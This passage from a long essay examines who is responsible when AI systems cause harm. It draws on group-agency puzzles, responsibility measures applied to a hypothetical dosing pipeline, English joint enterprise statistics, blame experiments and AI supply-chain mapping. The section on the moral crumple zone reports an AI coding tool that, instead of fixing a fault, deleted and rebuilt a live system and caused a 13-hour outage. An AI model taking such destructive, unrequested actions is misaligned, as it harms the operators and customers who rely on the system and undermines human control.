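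The two sides differ over how precise control and knowledge have to be. Those who see a gap must assume that people are responsible for a harm only if they could have predicted or steered the particular output that caused it. Their critics need only assume that people are responsible if they control whether and how a system is released and know what kinds of mistakes it makes. Ordinary blame fits the critics' view. The owner of a dog that bites is to blame for letting it loose in a playground, even though nobody could have predicted which child it would bite. The ICTY reasoned similarly about Stakić and the guards on the prisoner convoys.

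But the critics' assumption does not settle every case. Suppose all four companies had taken every reasonable precaution and the assistant had still made a dangerous mistake. Critics would presumably call this an accident, and Matthias accepts that such accidents happen. If a technician on Earth loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute radio delay, nobody is responsible and society bears the loss. For compensation, a careful company's AI failure is more like the exploding candle, because the company chose to sell the product and can insure against its failures, but for blame it is more like the sandstorm.

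Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that AI leads to too much responsibility, not too little. The responsibility in question is answerability, which means owing others an explanation and justification of what one did. On Kiener's view, people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if they were not at fault. The main example, borrowed from Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver would wrong the parents a second time if he dismissed the death as having nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what happened, even if he can only say that he did his best and failed.

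The same goes for everyone who contributes to a crash by a self-driving car, however small their contribution. Kiener concedes that most philosophers do not recognise this as a form of moral responsibility. Even if they did, this abundance of responsibility would not refute the gap Matthias describes, because many people can owe an explanation for a harm when nobody deserves blame for it.

Kiener's distinction is still useful because answerability can extend further than blame without being unjust. Suppose the fine-tuner could not have built the assistant without the second data supplier's dialogues. The supplier would then have contributed to the overdose, and anyone who sells dosing data is obliged to guard against dosing errors. It would owe the patient an answer, but it has a good one: it sold sound data and had received no complaints. It is reasonable to expect an innocent company to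 say that much, but others may treat its duty to answer as an admission of guilt.

Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) consider a related solution for opaque medical AI, in which people accept shared responsibility for harms even though they are not strictly blameworthy. It would help patients who want someone to face them, but few people are likely to volunteer if accepting responsibility also means paying. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, connect the whole debate with an older one about the significance of reactive attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. That seems right, because someone who thinks responsibility is mainly about deserving resentment will find more gaps than someone who thinks it is about owing an explanation.

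### When a company does what no manager wanted

*Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the AI responsibility gap is really either the problem of many hands or a question about collective agency, which is whether a group could be responsible when no individual is.

The philosopher Philip Pettit supports this with a puzzle about voting. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva 2024) quotes a version in which three members of an employee-owned firm are deciding whether to cut pay to finance safety measures. They vote on three issues and will cut pay only if all three win a majority. Each member votes against a different issue and therefore opposes the cut, but every issue passes by two votes to one, so the cut goes ahead.

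The same could happen at the fine-tuning company if it releases the assistant whenever a majority of its three managers accepts each of three statements.

| | The data are sound | The existing tests are enough | The hospital will check doses | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Manager B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Manager C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

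A company might release an AI assistant even though none of its managers thinks it should. Pettit concludes that a group can be responsible when none of its members is. In a passage quoted in *The problem of no hands* (Duijf and Van De Putte, 2021), he warns that if groups never had to answer for what they do, "the door will open to abuses", because people could organise themselves so that nobody was responsible.

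Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees reply that each manager could have voted no on all three statements. That was the best way to prevent the release, and none of them did it, so all three are responsible. They assume that insincere voting is acceptable, which is plausible in politics but less so here, because a manager who believes the data are sound would have to say otherwise. A simpler answer is that managers can usually object to the release. If the company's rules leave no room for this, whoever wrote them or kept them in force may also be to blame.

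Duijf and Van De Putte proved that, if insincere voting is acceptable, such a procedure always leaves someone responsible when its rule is monotonic. Roughly, this means that a yes on a given issue cannot favour the decision in some circumstances and count against it in others. The fine-tuning company's rule is monotonic, because another yes can only make a release more likely. A rule that made the decision depend on whether two answers matched would not be monotonic, and a member might then have no vote that was clearly safer than the alternative.

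It makes sense to hold the company responsible, whatever one thinks of the managers, because it has a procedure for making decisions, can change that procedure after an accident, and has money to pay the patient. In *Group agency and artificial intelligence*, Christian List compares companies with AI systems and tentatively suggests that AI systems might also qualify as responsible agents under certain conditions. But an assistant that owns nothing cannot compensate anyone, and blaming it would give the four companies another excuse to avoid responsibility.

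A pipeline lacks the shared decision-making that makes a company responsible. The data supplier, trainer, fine-tuner and hospital do not vote together or have any other procedure for combining their views into a common decision, and nobody can change the pipeline's policy as a board can change a company's. Each of the four may be a group agent, but they do not form another one together, so holding the pipeline responsible identifies nobody who can explain, apologise or pay compensation.

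Philosophers disagree about how far collective responsibility can help. In *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2022), Smith argues that a new understanding of collective responsibility can help resolve the problem of many hands and the AI gap. In *Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Taylor examines existing models and finds them of limited use, because some do not apply to AI and others identify a kind of collective responsibility that does not remove the problems of having nobody responsible. Taylor's conclusion is more convincing for separate companies linked by contracts, because a patient who learns that a collective is responsible still has to find a member of it to sue.

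The companies could become more like a group agent, for example by setting up a joint safety board with the power to withdraw the assistant. The board would be at fault if it ignored the complaint about the data. But if the second data supplier sat on the board and voted against a decision, somebody would have to decide whether the supplier shared the blame for it.

Collective responsibility can also become guilt by association. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, warn that if a group's responsibility passes to its members merely because they belong to it, praise and blame may fall on everyone indiscriminately. Canato (2025), in *Collective Risk Allocation and Restorative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, wants to distribute responsibility "across the entire ecosystem" of AI development and use, which, read literally, includes the innocent second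 data supplier. Canato's more specific proposal is safer because it would impose strict liability, outside criminal law, for violations of technical, ethical and safety standards, so a company that had violated none would not be liable.

Responsibility for the future is less risky to share than blame for the past. In *Shared Responsibility for the Use of AI*, Buddeberg describes a shared duty to examine whether AI systems and the norms that govern them are just. Everyone in a pipeline can have this duty because it does not imply wrongdoing.

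### How careful people can leave a void

Braham and van Hees use the term "responsibility void" for an outcome for which none of the people involved is responsible. To find out when this can happen, they set three conditions for individual responsibility:

1. The person's conduct resulted from an autonomous choice.
2. It was a causal factor in the outcome.
3. The person had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise.

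For the second condition they use the NESS test, under which conduct is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. Under the ordinary test, conduct is a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it. That test fails when there are more causes than necessary. If any two of the four lapses in the dosing case had been enough for the overdose, correcting just one would have made no difference, so no company would count as a cause under the ordinary test, while all four would under the NESS test. The wrong units and the missing pharmacist's check, for example, would have been sufficient together but not separately.

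The third condition is met if another choice would have made the person's own conduct less likely to contribute to the outcome, even if the person could not have prevented it. All four companies had such a choice, so there is no void in either version.

Voids can also arise when everyone has a justified but false belief that rules out what then happens. Braham and van Hees consider this rare in committees but are less confident about other settings. A failure to coordinate can also create a void. For example, two friends agree to meet but forget to say where, and one goes to Grand Central Station and the other to Café Central. Neither is responsible for the failure to meet, because neither could have made it less likely by choosing the other place.

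Pipelines are prone to such failures. Suppose a careful data supplier records every dose in millilitres, and a careful fine-tuner builds software that reads every number as milligrams. Both conventions are common, and either would be safe if both companies used it. If neither company can find out what the other does, neither can reduce the risk by switching, and the resulting overdose is nobody's fault. But if the supplier can label its columns, or the fine-tuner can email to ask about the units, the company that can do so has a safer option and can be at fault for not taking it. Such voids are therefore fairly easy to prevent.

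In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees prove that there is a limit to what any procedure can achieve. They consider three properties:

- Completeness: there are never any voids.
- Uniformity: everyone who is responsible for some feature of an outcome is responsible for exactly the same features.
- Non-dictatorship: no single person can force every possible outcome.

They prove that under any procedure without a dictator, some combination of choices leads either to a void or to fragmented responsibility, in which people answer for different features of the same outcome. In their example, a hiring committee is tied between Ben, Alice and Charlie, and the chairman casts the deciding vote for Ben. Ben and Alice work on social choice theory, while Charlie is an econometrician. The member who voted for Alice shares responsibility for hiring a social choice theorist but not for hiring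 a man, while the member who voted for Charlie shares responsibility for hiring a man but not for hiring a social choice theorist.

Braham and van Hees would rather accept fragmentation than voids or a dictator, though they worry that fragmentation is opaque and can be unfair when people have equal roles. In a pipeline the roles are unequal, and fragmentation is desirable. The data supplier is responsible for the wrong units, the trainer for the missing warning, the fine-tuner for the tests, and the hospital for the pharmacist's check.

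The theorem also helps to explain what is unusual about extended JCE. A court that convicts every member of a group of the same murder reaches uniform verdicts and holds someone responsible for the murder, even if no member was a dictator. It can do this only because it does not require each member to have contributed causally to the murder itself. A rule for AI pipelines that does require each participant to have contributed causally to the harm must allow verdicts to differ.

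### Scores for the four companies

Fragmentation raises the question of how much each company is responsible for. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern (2004) define a party's degree of responsibility as 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before its act becomes decisive. A party whose act was not a cause scores 0. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each of the six supporters was decisive, so k is 0 and each scores 1. If the vote is 11 to 0, five others would have to change sides before any one vote became decisive, so each voter scores 1/6.

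In the original dosing case, all four lapses were necessary, so each was already decisive and each company scores 1. In the variant where any two lapses are enough, a company's lapse becomes decisive only when exactly one other remains. Two of the other three must be corrected first, so k is 2 and each company scores 1/3.

The Shapley value, a way of dividing a total among players in game theory, is instead calculated by adding the lapses one at a time, in every possible order. A company's share is the proportion of orders in which its lapse turns a safe outcome into an overdose. Four lapses can be arranged in 24 orders. If all four are necessary, the last one always completes the overdose, and each company's lapse comes last in 6 orders. If any two are enough, the second one completes it, and each company's lapse comes second in 6 orders. Each company's share is therefore 1/4 in both versions.

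A third version shows how the measures can diverge. Suppose the overdose required the hospital's lapse and any one of the others.

| Version | Measure | Data supplier | Trainer | Fine-tuner | Hospital | Second data supplier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four lapses needed | Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| | Shapley share | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1 |
| Any two enough | Degree of responsibility | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 4/3 |
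| | Shapley share | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1 |
| Hospital's lapse and any other | Degree of responsibility | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| | Shapley share | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 3/4 | 0 | 1 |

A degree of responsibility measures how close one party's act was to being decisive. Several acts can be decisive at once, so the degrees are not shares and need not add up to one. Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. Kiener quotes the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's similar point that moral responsibility "is not to be cut up, like a pie". In the original case, a court that treated the degrees as shares of the damages would award the patient four times her loss.

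Shapley shares always add up to the whole, so they look better suited to dividing a bill. They also distinguish cases that have the same degree of responsibility. A voter who decides an election by 1 vote to 0 and one of the hundred voters who win it by 100 to 99 both have a degree of responsibility of 1, but their Shapley shares are 1 and 1/100. However, the shares don't show redundancy, since each company gets 1/4 whether its own care would have saved the patient or made no difference.

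### What the numbers leave out

Neither measure accounts for fault. If the data supplier had falsified the units on purpose, every number in the table would be the same. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that their definitions leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had.

Chockler and Halpern also propose a separate "degree of blame", which is a person's expected degree of responsibility, averaged over the situations the person thought possible before acting. In their example, a firing squad has ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none of them knows which. The one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

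If someone at the data supplier read the complaint and thought there was a one in ten chance that every later safeguard would fail, the supplier's degree of blame for the overdose is also 1/10. If nobody read the complaint or suspected an error, it is 0, which rewards ignorance. To address this, Chockler and Halpern let a court use the beliefs a person should have had. In their example, a doctor gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 given the doctor's actual beliefs, but high given the beliefs the doctor would have had after reading the literature and taking the patient's blood pressure.

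This is closer to the legal distinction between recklessness and negligence, but it still does not measure fault. The careful second data supplier knows that even a well-checked file may contain an undiscovered error, so its degree of blame for selling the file is slightly above 0. The calculation does not account for whether the risk was worth taking, and rules based on foresight alone have the same weakness.

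The second data supplier's score of 0 in the table also depends on the assumption that the assistant would have been built without its dialogues. If the fine-tuner could not have built it without them, withholding them would have prevented the overdose. In the original case, this innocent supplier would then have a degree of responsibility of 1 and a Shapley share of 1/5, the same as everyone else. Restoring the score to 0 requires comparing what the supplier did with what it ought to have done, which was to sell sound data. That standard has to come from a law, a contract or a shared understanding of reasonable care, because the mathematics does not supply it.

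A similar choice determines who counts as a party. In a puzzle Braham and van Hees mention, a neighbour promises to water a plant and lets it die. The Queen of England did not water it either, and nobody thinks she killed it, but only because the model leaves her out. Chockler and Halpern show that grouping people differently also changes their responsibility scores. If one variable represents the other ten voters in the 11 to 0 election, the remaining voter's score rises from 1/6 to 1/2.

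Corporate ownership could change the scores just as arbitrarily. Suppose that, in the variant where any two lapses are enough to cause the overdose, one corporation owns the data supplier, the trainer and the fine-tuner. Suppose also that a court treats them as a single party that commits all three lapses or none. The corporation's lapses would cause the overdose whatever the hospital did, and the hospital's lapse could not cause it alone, so the hospital's score falls to 0 on both measures even though it behaved as before.

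A court would also need evidence about what would have happened otherwise. The table assumes that repeated tests would certainly have exposed the wrong units, and experiments that trace a model's behaviour to its training data can only partly settle such questions. Probabilities may help, as in an example that Chockler and Halpern discuss. A farmer's insecticide raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%, and the neighbour catches one, at a cost of $300. A third of such colds are due to the spraying, so the farmer's degree of blame is 1/3, which suggests damages of $100. The same reasoning could apply to an overdose that either the assistant or an ordinary human slip might have caused, if the hospital knew how often each occurred.

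Even reliable scores may not measure what a court has to decide. Suppose two children each throw a rock and hit a $100 bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. Each child's degree of responsibility is 1/2. But under joint and several liability, which lets a victim claim the whole loss from any one of several liable parties, the owner can recover the full $100 from whichever child has the money. At most, the scores could determine what the children owe each other. If one rock arrives first, the child who threw the other scores 0, though Chockler and Halpern think a court would probably hold that child partly responsible.

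Chockler and Halpern suggest adding weights to reflect unequal contributions, but their example does not work. One person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch that can bear only 999 pounds, another dumps 100 pounds, and the porch collapses. They give each person a responsibility score of 1/2, but both loads were necessary, so by their own definition each person scores 1, and weighting does not change this. If either load alone could have broken the porch, weighting would help, and the scores would be 9/10 and 1/10. Even then, the weights would measure how much each person contributed, not how wrong it was to contribute.

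*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) defines the blameworthiness of a group and then apportions it among the members. For a pipeline, a court could first exclude every company that took reasonable care, which would protect the second data supplier however important its data were. It could then divide the loss among the rest. If the shares were equal in the original dosing case, a supplier that ignored a complaint would still owe as much as a trainer that left out a warning. Judges who thought one of these was worse would have to decide by how much, which they could not do by counting decisive acts.

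## Conviction records and experiments on how people assign blame

Jurors and prosecutors compare people's faults without a formula, and there is some evidence of how they do it. Courts in England and Wales have long convicted whole groups for a single killing, under rules that the UK Supreme Court narrowed in 2016. Psychologists have also asked people who was to blame in invented accidents.

### Did the narrower English rule let offenders escape?

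In *Jogee*, the court held that foreseeing a murder is not enough to make an accomplice guilty of it. If many convictions had depended on foresight alone, the number of convictions should have dropped after the ruling. In *Joint Enterprise*, Tuv, Mills and Waller (2026) looked for such a drop in Home Office and Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) records. They want the law narrowed further, so they had no obvious reason to understate or exaggerate the ruling's effect.

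Tuv and colleagues found hardly any change. The number of "secondary suspects" prosecuted for murder or manslaughter stayed much the same. Manslaughter convictions outnumbered murder convictions among these suspects only in 2016/17. Secondary suspects prosecuted for murder received 693 convictions of all kinds from 2010 to 2016, about half for murder or manslaughter and half for lesser offences. From 2017 to 2023 they received 931, and the share for murder or manslaughter was much larger, though the researchers doubt that the ruling caused this.

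The records don't suggest that large numbers of offenders escaped. But they measure the effect only crudely, because a secondary suspect is not the same as an accomplice. The Home Office marks one suspect in each case as the principal, normally the one with the most serious conviction or the longest sentence, and everyone else as secondary. If three men stab the victim, two of them are secondary suspects, even though prosecutors needed no special rule to convict them.

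The older CPS figures are even cruder. They count homicide cases with at least two or at least four defendants, and their definition of homicide includes attempted murder and causing death by dangerous driving. In Home Office data, the number of homicide cases with three or more suspects rose from 18 in 1984 to 54 in 2024. Groups may be killing more often, prosecutors may be charging more of the people present, or both.

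Since April 2024 prosecutors have had to flag every joint enterprise homicide case, which at least shows how many accomplices there are. In the year to March 2025, the CPS closed 168 such cases with 511 defendants. It classed 356 as principals, who allegedly committed the crime themselves, and 155 as secondary parties. *Jogee* matters only for some of the secondary parties. If one in ten secondary parties could have been convicted under the old rule but not the new one, that would be about 15 people a year, or 3% of all defendants. Normal variation in the homicide figures could easily hide a change of that size.

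The new rule also leaves prosecutors plenty of room. Van Sliedregt (2020) explains in *Joint Criminal Confusion* that an agreement or a supportive presence can count as encouragement, and that jurors may still treat foresight as evidence of intention. In one case that Tuv and colleagues describe, a 20-year-old they call Ian ran towards a street fight in which another man stabbed someone to death. Prosecutors first argued that Ian had assisted the killing by distracting the victim's friends. When video showed that the fatal blow had come before he arrived, they argued that he had encouraged it. The jury acquitted him, but by then he had spent six months in prison awaiting trial. The account comes largely from his family, and one case cannot show how often this happens.

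On balance, the records fit better with the view that the ruling changed little than with the view that it let offenders escape. Neither conclusion is secure, because there is no control group. For example, if groups killed more often after 2016, the chance of conviction could have fallen even though the total number of convictions stayed stable. A comparison with Australia, which kept the old rule, would be more informative if both countries recorded accomplices in the same way.

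Appeals also do little to show how many convictions under the old rule depended on foresight. People convicted under that rule who missed the ordinary deadline must show that they suffered a substantial injustice, which is harder than showing that the judge misdescribed the law. According to The Justice Gap's *CPS guidance on joint enterprise ‘fails to get to grips’ with problem*, the courts rejected all of the first group of appeals in October 2016.

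A 2018 California law, Senate Bill 1437, ended murder liability for accomplices whose only link to the killing was that it was a natural and probable consequence of the crime they had helped with. It also narrowed the felony murder rule, under which anyone who took part in a robbery or another listed crime could be guilty of murder if somebody died. In most cases, prosecutors must now prove that the defendant was the killer, helped the killer and intended to kill, or was a major participant who showed reckless indifference to human life. Prisoners can ask a court to reconsider their old convictions under the new test.

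Each successful petition identifies a conviction that depended on the broader rule, and no English figure does this. But a count of petitions would omit prisoners who never applied, and it could not be used to tell whether the rule change affected later crime.

English law may change again. The Law Commission is reviewing the law of homicide and has included joint enterprise in its call for evidence. Lord Garnier urged the Commission to speed up in a debate in February 2026, but as of that April the government had made no firm commitment to reform. Tuv and colleagues would require each defendant to have made a material contribution to the crime, much as Danner and Martinez proposed for war-crimes courts. Tuv and colleagues would also require prosecutors to set out each defendant's conduct, role and intent before bringing charges.

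### Who counts as part of the group

Critics of joint enterprise in war-crimes courts worried about how prosecutors decide who belongs to a group. In England, the same worry is mainly about race. The table gives the CPS figures for the year to March 2025, with percentages for secondary parties calculated from the CPS counts.

| Self-defined ethnicity | Defendants | Share of all defendants | Classed as secondary parties |
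|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53 | 10.4% | 21 (40%) |
| Black | 129 | 25.2% | 34 (26%) |
| Mixed | 40 | 7.8% | 15 (38%) |
| Other | 11 | 2.2% | 2 (18%) |
| White | 185 | 36.2% | 59 (32%) |
| Unknown | 93 | 18.2% | 24 (26%) |

Black people made up 4.0% of the population in the 2021 census and a quarter of these defendants. Excluding defendants of unknown ethnicity raises the Black share to 31%, though those defendants may differ from the rest. Ethnicity is missing most often in London, where it is unknown for 39% of defendants.

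A comparison with the whole population cannot show where the difference arises, since most people are never near a killing. Among people convicted of homicide from 2005 to 2024, Tuv and colleagues report that about three in ten Black people were in cases with four or more defendants, against about one in ten White people. Something about group cases therefore seems to add to the disparity. Patterns of offending might differ, or police and prosecutors might be quicker to treat young Black men as a group acting together. Tuv and colleagues favour the second explanation and cite other research for it, but conviction totals cannot distinguish between the two.

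The table also shows that a smaller proportion of Black defendants than of White defendants were secondary parties. This counts against a simple version of the complaint, that prosecutors mostly bring in Black defendants as accomplices. It is only weak evidence, because prosecutors classify the defendants themselves and can describe someone on the edge of a fight as a joint principal.

The Howard League, a prison reform charity, reports that the CPS counted 188 cases and 538 defendants the following year, 2025-26, of whom 17.7% were Black and 12.8% Asian. The Black share fell, but it is too early to call this a trend, because ethnicity was unknown for just over 20% of defendants and a single case with ten defendants can move a percentage by almost two points.

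Talk of gangs might be one way that association becomes evidence of guilt. For *Dangerous associations* (2016), Williams and Clarke sent questionnaires to 550 prisoners and received 241 replies. According to the study's summary, more than three-quarters of the minority ethnic prisoners said the prosecution had claimed they were in a gang, compared with 39% of the white prisoners.

That difference is large, but the sample limits what can be concluded from it. All the prisoners were in contact with the campaign group JENGbA (Joint Enterprise Not Guilty by Association), and fewer than half of those who received the questionnaire returned it. The sample included no one whom a jury had acquitted. The answers also depend on prisoners' memories of what prosecutors said. By comparison, the CPS says its prosecutors sought to use gang evidence in 21 of the 168 cases closed in 2024-25. The two figures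 cover different years, and a prisoner may remember a hint about gangs that a prosecutor would not have recorded.

The better evidence in Williams and Clarke comes from police lists of supposed gang members. In Manchester, 21% of those listed had no risk assessment, which indicated that they had never been convicted of a crime, and another 21% had no conviction in the previous three years. People who live near gang members or are friends with them may know a lot about them, but that does not show that they helped with any particular crime.

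A Birmingham case shows how such evidence can enter a trial. In 2004, 11 men tried to force their way into a nightclub, and one of them shot a doorman dead. Prosecutors planned to call evidence that the defendants belonged to the Johnson Crew gang, but the only direct link was a tattoo on one man's chest. The judge told jurors that the gang issue was "simply irrelevant" to the other defendants. The jury convicted six men of murder, although there was no sure proof of who had fired. Nobody can tell from the verdicts whether jurors ignored what they had heard about the gang.

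Juries reject some weak cases. In the CPS figures, 272 defendants were convicted or acquitted at trial, and 61 of them (22%) were acquitted. YJLC's *Joint Enterprise* (2025) describes a study in which the charity APPEAL watched 17 trials of 63 defendants. In one trial, prosecutors relied on silent video and brief phone calls to argue that two 15-year-old boys on bicycles had supported a man who stabbed someone. The jury acquitted both boys.

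However, defendants can spend a long time in custody before they are acquitted. According to Tuv and colleagues, the defendants in the 17 trials spent about 20,000 days in custody before their cases ended, 7,000 of them served by people who were then acquitted or given no custodial sentence. APPEAL, a critic of joint enterprise, watched trials at only one court, so its cases may not be typical. The days in custody are still a real harm of relying on juries to remove people who should not have been charged.

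Sentencing does not reliably correct an overbroad verdict either. In England, being a secondary party is not a formal reason for a shorter sentence, and everyone convicted of murder receives a life sentence, though judges can vary the minimum term. Two brothers who were not at the scene of a fatal stabbing received minimum terms of 16½ years, while the man who used the knife received 25. The brothers' terms were longer than the usual starting point for the stabber himself would have been a few years earlier. Among secondary suspects convicted of manslaughter, the share sentenced to more than ten years, excluding life sentences, rose from 7% in 2012 to 42% in 2022. Sentences for serious crimes rose generally in this period, so joint enterprise did not cause the increase, but it exposes more people to it.

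### Foreseeability after the event

Courts decide what was foreseeable after they know what happened, and this knowledge distorts their judgment. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski's *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995) tested its effect on judgments of negligence. One group of participants considered, before any flood, whether a city should take further precautions against a flood that could damage a riverside property. Another group was given much the same evidence after a flood had happened, and judged whether the city had been negligent not to take those precautions.

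About three-quarters of the first group thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the precautions. Most of the second group thought it was negligent not to take them, and they also gave higher estimates of how likely the flood had been. Another group received instructions meant to counteract the bias, but these made no significant difference.

The city could therefore have made the choice most people would have recommended and still lost in court. The same could happen to the careful second data supplier in the dosing case. Before the overdose, its managers might reasonably have thought that a well-checked file needed no further review. Afterwards, a list of possible dosing errors from their own records could look like a prediction of the overdose.

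The experiment tested judgments about what a reasonable decision-maker should have foreseen. Under extended JCE, courts must also decide what the accused did foresee. Kamin and Rachlinski did not test this, but courts usually have to infer it from circumstances and could easily make the same mistake. Unlike jurors at a trial, the participants did not hear weeks of evidence or question their first reactions in a jury room, and their decisions did not affect a real defendant. Deliberation might reduce the bias or strengthen it.

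Hindsight bias is a reason to prefer evidence that existed before the harm. An earlier complaint about wrong units, for example, shows that the first data supplier had the chance to know about the error, whatever happened later. Hindsight bias is also a reason for regulators to decide in advance which tests a fine-tuner must repeat, since they can then weigh the cost of the tests without knowing which patient will be hurt. The bias is harder to avoid under a rule that bases responsibility only on whether somebody could have predicted an overdose.

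### When a person and a machine both make mistakes

Edmond Awad and colleagues, in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), studied how people divide blame between humans and machines. Participants read stories in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could step in, and either could be a human or a machine.

When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine shared control of a car and both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues inferred that the public may underreact to faulty automation, so leaving safety standards to juries could fail to control it.

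The dosing case is of the second kind, because the assistant gave a wrong dose and the hospital had switched off the pharmacist's check. If jurors reacted in the same way, they would blame the hospital too much and the companies behind the assistant too little. This is a guess, because people may judge managers' decision to switch off a check differently from a driver's momentary lapse. Stories about cars also cannot show how people would divide blame among a data supplier, a trainer and a fine-tuner.

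Gabriel Lima, Nina Grgić-Hlača and Meeyoung Cha studied a situation closer to an AI development pipeline in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), asking separately about AI systems, their designers and their users. In three studies with 1,153 participants, people blamed designers and users more when they thought the system's behaviour was unfair or harmful. Those judgments had little or no effect on how much they blamed the system itself, which depended on whether they thought it was appropriate to blame a machine at all. The system's ability to explain its decisions did not affect how much people blamed any of the three.

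This suggests that people who blame an AI system do not necessarily excuse the humans, and that an explanation feature will not protect a company from blame, though it may help show what went wrong. But "designers" is a single category, and in the dosing case it would have to cover both the trainer that left out a warning and the fine-tuner that skipped the tests. An experiment on pipelines would vary one company's fault at a time and include a careful supplier, to see whether participants blamed it merely for being part of the pipeline.

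An earlier study by Lima and colleagues, *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), compared human and AI decision-makers in bail cases. Participants blamed the two to a similar degree for the same task, but held the humans more responsible for present and future conduct. That fits the distinction between blame for past harm and a duty to prevent future harm. However, blaming a machine in a questionnaire has no consequences, and a jury that did so would still have to decide who should pay.

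The human nearest to a harm can get less blame for following a machine's advice than for rejecting it. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer gave 2,000 American adults one of four stories in which an AI system advised a doctor and the patient came to harm. If the system had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. If it had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not similarly protect the doctor. Jurors might therefore sympathize with a doctor who accepted a normal-looking dose from the hospital assistant. The participants judged only the doctor, so the study does not show whether they would have blamed the hospital, the software companies or nobody instead.

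### The moral crumple zone

The experiment with cars appears to support Madeleine Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone, which came from the history of accidents. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that blaming the human operator similarly protects the automated system and its makers.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, where operators misunderstood the state of the reactor partly because of a misleading indicator light. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control while flying by hand. People made mistakes in both cases, but the design of the controls and the division of work between human and machine made those mistakes more likely. Historical examples can show how blame shifts to an operator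 but not how often this happens, because accidents in which investigators blamed the manufacturer make less striking examples.

Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, apply the idea to a failure at Amazon in December 2025. Kiro, an AI coding tool, was assigned to fix a fault in a service that customers use to track their spending. Instead, it deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage in mainland China. Amazon attributed this to "user error", because an engineer had overly broad permissions. Amazon normally required two people to approve such changes but had not extended this rule to the AI tool.

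Medsker and Virmani conclude that the engineer took the blame for something nobody had time to stop. This slightly overstates the case, since they do not report that the engineer suffered any penalty, and excessive permissions are a real fault. But somebody had also decided to let the tool make destructive changes without a second approval, and the phrase "user error" omits that decision. Amazon both made and used the tool, so blaming the user also protected its product's reputation.

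Requiring a human to approve an AI system's decisions can create a crumple zone if the approval is a formality. Medsker and Virmani list three things a reviewer needs: information about why the system proposes an action and whether the action can be undone, enough time to consider it, and the power to stop it. The list can also help decide whether a reviewer deserves blame. Suppose a nurse in the dosing case gave the 5 millilitres on the assistant's instructions. If the screen showed only the volume and the hospital expected her to give it within a minute, she had neither the information nor the time to catch the error. If the screen also showed 50 milligrams beside a prescription for 5 milligrams, and she could have called the pharmacist, she would share some of the blame with the managers who removed the check.

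## Studies of what each company in an AI supply chain can see and control

Companies should face the same test of knowledge and power as the nurse. A company has a good excuse if it could not have known about a hazard or could have done nothing about it, but not if it chose not to look. Researchers have tried to find out which companies could have known about hazards and acted on them by mapping the links between companies, interviewing their engineers and checking the documentation that comes with models and datasets.

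### A map of who supplies whom

For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Sarah Cen and colleagues started with 36 major model providers. Their software searched Google for news of each provider's deals and partnerships, month by month from November 2022 to October 2026. They then used a language model to extract who supplied, funded or owned whom from more than 13,000 documents. Merging duplicate names and dropping organisations that rarely appeared left a network of 4,520 organisations. Of the 50 relationships the researchers tried to check by hand, 45 matched their sources on every point, one had the wrong status, and four could not be checked.

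The map shows that Scale AI, a data company, has prepared training data for Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Meta, so one supplier's bad labelling could affect several competing trainers. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, gained access to OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft. At least 1,000 organisations are within two steps downstream of Google. But a chain of links on the map does not prove that a product passed all the way along it. If Google supplies one company and that company supplies another, the last may use nothing that Google made. Blaming Google for a fault in the last company's product would be guilt by association if the map were the only evidence.

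The network is also concentrated. The best-connected tenth of companies account for about 80% of all links between companies, 85% of links involving models and 71% of links involving data. These percentages are based on reported relationships, not sales, so a company that attracts a lot of news scores highly. The search also began with model providers, so it was likely to find them at the centre.

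Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising, but their measures conflict. The share held by the best-connected tenth of companies has risen since late 2023. The number of equally connected companies that would produce the same overall score has also risen, which suggests that concentration is falling.

Public documents leave out private deals and contain the least information about companies far from the big model providers in the supply chain. In the dosing case, a regulator might use such a map to find companies that depend on the trainer. The map would probably omit both data suppliers, since a small firm that sells one file to a medical software company rarely makes the news.

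### How far a company can see

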